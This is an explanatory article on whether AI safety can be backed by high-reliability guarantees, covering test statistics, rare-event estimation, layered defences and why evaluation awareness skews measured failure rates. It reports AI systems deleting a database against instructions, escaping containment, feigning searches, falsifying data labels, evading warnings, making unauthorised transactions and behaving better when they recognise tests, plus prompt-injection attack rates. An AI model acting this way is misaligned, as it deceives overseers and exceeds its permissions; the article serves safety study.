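# High-reliability guarantees for AI safety: what testing, interpretability, proof and layered defences can deliver

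## What a high-reliability claim about an AI system says

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail and how to show, before a system enters service, that it will fail rarely enough. Engineers apply it to aircraft, nuclear power stations and railways, and express the results as numbers. For example, a flight control system may have to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can support a similar claim that a capable AI model will almost never cause a catastrophe, either by helping a person do mass harm or by acting against the people who run it.

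AI safety has no agreed reliability target. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, which allows one miss in every thousand potential catastrophes. The airliner standard of one in a billion is measured per hour of flight, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### The parts of a claim

Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. High reliability means that the probability of failure is low enough to be acceptable even when a failure could be catastrophic.

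For a system that runs continuously, engineers work with a failure rate, written λ (lambda), the expected number of failures per hour. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter on the reliability of ageing equipment, the most commonly used formula for the probability of running t hours without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

The formula assumes that λ stays constant. If λ is one failure per thousand hours, the system has a 99.9% chance of running without failure for an hour, a 97.6% chance for a day, and about a 1 in 6,000 chance for a year.

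Other systems act only when needed. A nuclear reactor's protection system has to act only when the reactor exceeds its limits, so its failures per hour matter less than the chance that it fails when called on. Littlewood (2000) distinguishes these two measures in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* and calls the second the probability of failure on demand. For a chatbot, the natural unit of demand is one request. For an AI agent, a model that calls software tools and carries out sequences of actions, the unit could be a task, an hour of work or a single tool call, and the probability of failure depends on which is chosen.

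Every such number also depends on the operating profile, the mix of inputs and situations a system encounters in use. Littlewood points out that people talk about a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and he knew of no way to use tests on one selection of inputs to calculate a program's reliability on a different selection.

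The last part of the claim is a confidence level, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the number. Littlewood calculates that a protection system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before an engineer can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. A system worse than claimed would handle that many without a failure less than one time in a hundred. For 95% confidence, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give a figure of about 3,000 demands in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

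Readers learn little from a claim that lacks these parts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Suppose another vendor advertises a database agent as "99.9% reliable".

- The vendor has not defined a failure. The remaining 0.1% could be badly formatted tables or deleted databases.
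- The vendor has not given the unit. If the 0.1% applies to each command, and a task takes fifty commands, about 5% of tasks go wrong.
- The operating profile is missing. A figure from routine tidying has no bearing on a customer who moves old records between systems, let alone on an outsider who feeds the agent hostile instructions.
- So is the confidence level. If the evidence is 100 clean test runs, an agent that fails on 1% of tasks would pass that test more than a third of the time.

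An informative claim would be that, on maintenance tasks drawn at random from customers' logs, the agent deletes data without authorisation in at most one task in 1,000. The claim would have 99% confidence, based on 4,600 tasks without such a deletion. For a customer who runs 10,000 tasks a day, it would still allow ten unauthorised deletions a day.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) make the same demand in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Under what they call a reliability triangle, a claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They also require developers to retest whatever is affected when a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, because the old evidence may no longer hold. This is a heavy burden for AI developers, who change their products often. Pan, Hong and Xie decline to calculate failure rates from published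 AI incidents because nobody has recorded the total number of tasks or hours of use in which those incidents occurred.

### Yardsticks from other industries

The reference standard for industrial equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, and defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on the probability of failure.

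| Level | Systems that act on demand: failures per demand | Systems that run continuously: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

Authors sometimes quote these limits loosely. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of the band; in a table from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 4 begins at 1 in 10,000. Ladkin and Littlewood object, more seriously, that the standard attaches a reliability figure to each safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software performing the function meets its share of that figure. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has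 adequately demonstrated the software's share to assessors.

The most famous reliability target comes from aviation. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration asks that each catastrophic failure condition have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s, when the British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left one per ten million hours for all such causes together. Because checking every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways its systems could fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

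The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals. Designers must also assume that any single part will fail, however improbable, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not count as compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

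Nuclear engineers have accepted much weaker figures for software. The operators of Sizewell B, a British power station, originally needed its software-based protection system to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³. The reliability a component needs depends on the rest of the system, and 10⁻³ turned out to be enough once they had re-examined the safety of the wider plant, which also had a much simpler hard-wired backup.

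Nobody has settled where AI belongs on this scale. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use levels of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹², the last for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. A figure that low may be reasonable for a heavily used system. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a billion fails catastrophically, it will have about one catastrophic failure a day.

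### Wear, design faults and deliberate action

A system can fail because a part wears out or breaks by chance. Engineers developed the classical methods for this kind of failure. The failure rate over a machine's life often follows a "bathtub" curve. It is high at first while weak parts drop out, stays low and flat for a long time, then rises as the machine ages. The formula R(t) = e^(−λt) applies on the flat stretch, where the failure rate λ is constant. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its statistics handbook that the exponential distribution behind this formula is the only one with a constant failure rate. An engineer can estimate λ by running many copies of a bearing and counting the failures, and bearings don't behave differently because they are being measured. A spare helps, because two bearings seldom break in the same hour by chance.

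Design faults behave differently. Every copy of a program fails whenever it meets an input that exposes a mistake in it, so an identical spare is no help. Littlewood argues that engineers still need probabilities here, because nobody knows when such an input will arrive, and this uncertainty gives the program a failure rate in use. He quotes the aviation industry's 1992 software guidance, which sets no numerical requirements because no method of estimating the probability of remaining errors could be trusted to the level required. The FAA relies instead on development assurance, meaning planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. It reserves probability figures for hazards it calls "statistically controllable", so the billion-hour figure does not rest on a measured failure rate for flight software. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to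 put numbers on flight crew errors, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to count human reviewers among an AI system's safeguards and give them a percentage.

Deliberate action undermines Littlewood's argument, because a rare fault gives a low failure rate only as long as nobody knows which input triggers it. Someone who knows can supply that input repeatedly. Ladkin and Littlewood note in a footnote that some critical software has a maintenance mode in which its normal function routinely fails, and that a malicious insider who knows how to switch it on could make the software fail almost continually, whatever its past record. They set the problem aside as a security matter. The FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, and Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their measurements. Each exclusion is reasonable for its purpose, but together they mean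 that the most developed methods for quantifying failure do not cover an adaptive attacker, a person or model that changes its approach in response to the safeguards it meets.

An AI system may itself be the attacker. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations from 2026 in which AI agents defeated their containment, or used an available route out of it, and affected real systems. The testers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards, so these cases show that such behaviour occurs but not how often it would occur in normal service. Unlike a mechanical part such as a bearing, a model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If it behaves better under test than in use, its clean test record comes from a different operating profile.

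### Reliability and safety

A system can reliably do the wrong thing. If a model's stated function is to comply with requests, it performs flawlessly by complying with all of them, including one for help with a weapon. A model that refuses everything is safe in that respect but useless. A system can also fail without causing danger. In an example from Ladkin and Littlewood, a safety function fails to respond when a faulty sensor reports a spike in a reactor vessel's temperature, but there is no danger because the vessel is not hot.

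Harm can also arise when every component, examined alone, appears to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and the technician accepts it, which leads to an incorrect action. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby treat safety as a property of the whole system. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is needed. Their advice is easiest to follow when the use is narrow, because a general-purpose model ends up in settings that its developer never listed, and somebody has to assess each of them.

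Averages hide how severe individual failures are. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability, measured by consistency, robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They exclude safety from the combined score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well.

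### Layers, and four routes to a guarantee

When no single safeguard is good enough, engineers use several, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This is called defence in depth. For an AI model, the layers might be safety training, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that watches the model's actions, and a human reviewer. The psychologist James Reason compared the barriers in an organisation to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open and close at random. Harm gets through when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on how health workers understand this comparison, notes its emphasis on randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That emphasis suits hospital errors, but an adaptive attacker searches for the holes. Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards can give a very low overall rate, but the calculation is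 valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

A guarantee in this field is a claim backed by statistics, proof or structured argument. People who want one for an AI model can try four approaches. They can test the model and calculate a failure rate from the results. They can study its internals, which is called interpretability. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more from this approach than Nanda does. They can try to prove mathematically that certain failures are impossible. Or they can layer imperfect safeguards and argue that the combination is stronger than any one of them. Testing is the oldest approach and the only one that measures a failure rate directly.

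## How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

The number of tests an engineer needs rises in proportion to the reliability claimed. Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n tests without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, provided that a system with failure probability p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

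(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which explains Littlewood's figure of about 4,600 demands for a limit of one failure in 1,000. For a system that runs continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of the number of tests.

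| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

To have a good chance of passing, the system must also have a true failure rate well below the target. A system that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing, while one with a failure rate ten times lower passes about three times in four. If the engineer decides in advance to tolerate one failure, the required test length grows to about 4.7/p. Repairing the fault instead creates a new program, so testing must start again from zero.

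### Life-critical software

Butler and Finelli (1991), of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded from arithmetic of this kind in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives a fuller version of their argument. Their main example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure rate runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought such systems would usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

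But programmers normally fix each bug they find and test again, and the record of failures contains some information about the latest version. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and extrapolates it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The figures lie roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To meet the ten-hour target while handling ten inputs a second, the program would have to fail on fewer than three inputs in 10¹⁵. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but testers would take 340,000 years on average to find the 23rd bug. Across the experiment's six programs, the equivalent figures range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and all of them assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

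Butler and Finelli also considered fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote. The system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, a figure calculated entirely from rates that testers can measure. But experiments on separately written programs have contradicted the assumption of independence. Without it, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

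Testing can't settle whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a century and probably see no joint failure. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. To rule out joint failures at the rate that matters, they would have to test the whole system for as long as if it had only one version.

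According to Butler and Finelli, this means engineers must either accept weaker reliability requirements or give up on measurement. The operators of Sizewell B accepted a weaker requirement, and the FAA does not rely on a measured failure rate for flight software.

### What prior knowledge can add

The 3/p rule leaves out everything an engineer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as prior beliefs, which the test results then update. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much this helps and reached a discouraging conclusion.

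Take an engineer who knows nothing about the failure rate λ and considers every value equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t clean hours the engineer weights each possible λ by that amount. Averaging the chance of surviving a further s hours over these weights gives

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A year without failure therefore justifies even odds of another such year, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of 999 more. Other ways of expressing ignorance change the one-half figure somewhat (a common alternative gives 71%), but under any of them, a year of testing is still not evidence about a thousand years.

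To do better, the engineer must start with a strong belief that the system is reliable. An engineer who can test for 10,000 hours and wants to be 50% confident of a billion hours without failure needs prior beliefs equivalent to almost a billion hours of failure-free operation. The test then contributes about 1/100,000 of the confidence.

A more promising kind of prior belief is that the program may contain no faults at all. Suppose an engineer gives this a 50% chance, and considers all failure probabilities equally likely if the program does have faults. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of failure on the next demand is only about 1 in 9 million. But this result depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about a faulty program. If the engineer instead assumes it would fail once in 3,000 demands, a rate that 3,000 tests can easily miss, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. The engineer therefore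 needs a good reason for the 50% and also has to know how often the program would fail if it had faults. A mathematical proof about a short program might justify the 50%.

### Cases in which testing is enough

Much useful software does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can sometimes measure as much reliability as they need. An automated test environment at the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore worked, ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails at most once in a million demands takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which 32 such cores would finish in under eight minutes. The same cores could test every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and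 three on-off flags, about 134 million combinations, within a day. For a monitor that must shut a system down under certain conditions, it may be enough to test every input that should trigger the shutdown.

Ashmore thinks even a rough figure for software's failure rate is worth having, because engineers who guess may improve the wrong part. He describes a system that fails if component C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². If the engineers assume an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, C looks like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup together contribute 10⁻⁴ and deserve attention first.

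Ashmore disagrees with Butler and Finelli less than the titles suggest. His calculation also requires test inputs that match real use, test hardware that matches the real hardware, and an automatic way to recognise wrong answers (a test oracle). For software that runs continuously, his figure becomes 4.61 million hours, which he concedes is barely plausible. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they put the test time for their ten-hour target at 16 days.

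A language model resembles both kinds of system in some ways. It answers separate requests, developers can run many copies of it, and three million test requests are affordable. So if a computer can recognise a behaviour, a developer could run enough tests to demonstrate that it occurs in fewer than one in a million requests. But developers cannot test every possible prompt. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens.

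The test oracle, the method for deciding whether each answer is harmful, is a harder problem. Nobody can read three million answers, so developers use another model as a judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, people still have to check 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the harmful answers, the developer needs twice as many tests to demonstrate the same failure rate, and has to know the judge's miss rate to calculate that number.

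One in a million is also a high failure rate for a popular service. At a billion uses a week, it produces about 1,000 failures a week, or 52,000 a year. Reducing the expected number to one a year would require a rate of about two in 100 billion. Demonstrating that rate takes around 156 billion clean tests, equal to three years of the service's entire traffic. Under the 3/p rule, showing that a system will have at most one failure on average over any period takes three times as many clean tests as there will be uses in that period. The operator could collect the evidence after release, but if the failure is a catastrophe, that means waiting to see whether one happens.

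### Estimating rates too low to sample

An ordinary test records only whether the system failed. Several groups have tried to estimate very low failure rates by using more information, such as how close the model came to failing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started this work for language models. Wu and Hilton try to estimate the probability that an input drawn from a precisely defined distribution leads to a certain kind of output, when that probability is too small for random sampling to reveal.

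Wu and Hilton used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions in which each token was chosen independently. The rare event was the model picking one particular token as its next output. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and model to find the true probabilities, and selected events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

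One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the event more common. To correct for this, each occurrence of the event on an input x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the input's probabilities under the original and new distributions. The average over all the samples is then correct in expectation. The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses numbers computed inside the model. In its best version, Wu and Hilton split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across samples, turning 65,000 observations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

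Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it is likely to fail when such inputs are well hidden. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton are therefore still interested in activation extrapolation, despite its worse results.

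Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same small models and examined the errors more closely. For the rarest events, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, which is the worst possible estimate for safety purposes because it implies the event cannot happen. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the raw estimates before scoring them, but nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

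Parulekar and Liu's method reaches the rare event in stages. It finds internal states that come somewhat close to producing the target token, generates more states like them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the proportions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep one state in ten would give an estimate of one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older extrapolation method did best because it erred towards overestimates. The new method still depends on an assumed distribution of internal states, and some of its estimates were far too low where that assumption fitted badly.

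Larger models add another kind of chance, because their words are usually sampled partly at random and the same request can get a different answer each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models that had undergone safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the best results, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An engineer therefore can't assume a 50% chance that these models are faultless and rely on a few thousand clean tests to demonstrate a low failure rate.

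Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples each time. They sampled answers from a deliberately less safe variant of the model and reweighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. A failure that rare would usually not appear in 500 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge, and each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. Harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

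A developer wants to know about requests that nobody has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approach this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. For each test query they find the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast then proceeds as follows:

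1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher than it.
3. Fit a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, theory predicts that the extreme end of this plot is nearly straight.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the worst query among n.

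The main experiment generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

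The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The absolute errors stayed below 0.02 because many of the probabilities were tiny, but the purpose of the method is to estimate tiny probabilities accurately.

Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability growth models applies here too. Jones and colleagues checked their line over at most three orders of magnitude, because a check at real scale would require millions or billions of queries. They expect the line to extend further, but leave estimates of the forecasts' uncertainty to later work. Without those estimates, an engineer can't turn a forecast into a claim with a confidence level. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same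 distribution as real ones and that attackers do not adapt. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also make the forecast wrong. Angell and colleagues combine the same branch of statistics with more direct estimates of harm, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new queries.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this analysis to twelve models, including two of the most recent, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method works in stages, like Parulekar and Liu's, but needs only the model's answers, and it produced estimates with as few as 200 queries. For the two commercial models, the behaviour measured was producing far too much text, which is easy to measure and costly but not catastrophic.

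Eshra and colleagues used a mathematical rule to build prompts from a second model's vocabulary, so that the distribution of prompts was precisely defined. These prompts may not resemble anything a customer would type. When they changed the second model, the estimated probabilities changed substantially. They present the figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, and warn against reading them as the rate of the behaviour in deployment.

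## Whether measured failure rates hold in use

A failure rate measured in testing holds in use only if people use the system that was tested and the tests have the same operating profile as real use. The 3/n rule depends on both conditions, but AI models often fail to meet them. Developers replace a model every few months, users make requests that nobody tested, attackers adapt to the model, and the model may recognise the tests.

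### New versions and unfamiliar situations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the rates observed in use. In one kind, which they call calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

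For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in service than they changed from that model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

Small differences in a situation can change failure rates just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released that September, describes one by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the stricter wording would report a rate 30 times too low for customers whose instructions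 don't mention internet access.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI builds many of its tests from requests that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but an operator can't use them to calculate how many failures to expect.

### Attackers and published rates

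A safeguard's miss rate means little without its false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks. The miss rate also depends on the attacker, and is generally higher in adaptive testing than with a fixed set of attacks, because an adaptive attacker can learn from each refusal and try again.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests measure only a model's trained refusals, because OpenAI runs them without the classifiers it uses in production. In these tests, attackers try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In the adaptive version, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This is the right way to score a safeguard against catastrophe, because one successful attack is enough to cause it.

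Published failure rates depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 attacks collected from its own competitions against a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. It estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, so neither figure can be used to check the other, and an attacker who studied Astra in particular might have a higher success rate than either.

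A safeguard's effect can also change when the developer replaces the model it is used with. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to ask the user before acting, for example before a purchase. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, a reduction of about four-fifths. It cut Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, a reduction of just over a third. Assuming the same proportional reduction as for Sol would have led to a prediction of about 1.3% for Astra.

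### Tests that the model recognises

Suppose a developer runs 3 million tests without a failure and claims, with 95% confidence, that the model fails at most once in a million uses. Suppose also that the model recognises 99% of the tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Those 2.97 million tests are then no evidence about real use. At the same confidence level, the other 30,000 support a limit of 3/30,000, or one failure in 10,000 uses. At a billion uses a week, this limit allows 100,000 failures a week instead of 1,000.

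More generally, if the model recognises a share r of n tests, the limit becomes

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

The developer does not know r. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the tests it does not recognise may differ from real requests in other ways.

Estimates of r depend on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to tell tests from real use from its tendency to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. Researchers measure the ability by asking the model. Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as a test or real use, and monitors searched the original model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it was thinking about being tested or graded.

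| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning states that this is a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

If r is 26.8% for the scheming tests, 3 million clean tests would support a limit of about 1.4 failures in a million. If r is 99.99%, only 300 of those tests would be unrecognised, and the limit would be one in 100. The true value of r may lie anywhere between these two figures, because a model that can pick out tests when asked doesn't necessarily do so unasked.

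Models from several developers can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* reports that on an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. According to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

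More recent models mention being evaluated more often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra did so in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Astra rarely misbehaved. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator of another leading model declined to give an alignment verdict for the same reason.

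Counting such statements probably misses some cases. Anthropic says in its report on Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real-use prompts by the internal activity of each of the six models it studied.

Anthropic now also looks for evidence of test awareness in the model's internals. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading those internals reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.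 The 43% can't be compared with Apollo's 41.1%, which counts statements in the reasoning whether or not they affected the model's behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the measured failure rates.

### The direction of the error

Models that are aware of being tested can look less safe than they are in use, so testers cannot assume that their results are optimistic. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, such as a message denying access, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test than in the logs, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage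 points.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Their reasoning also mentioned being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use, so awareness can affect behaviour outside tests. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

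On OpenAI's test for respecting warnings, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the obstacle in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The real rates may be lower for both. According to Infobae, OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that evaluation awareness can lead it to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in use.

### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues do this by reusing real conversations:

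1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour.
4. After release, count the same things in real use and compare.

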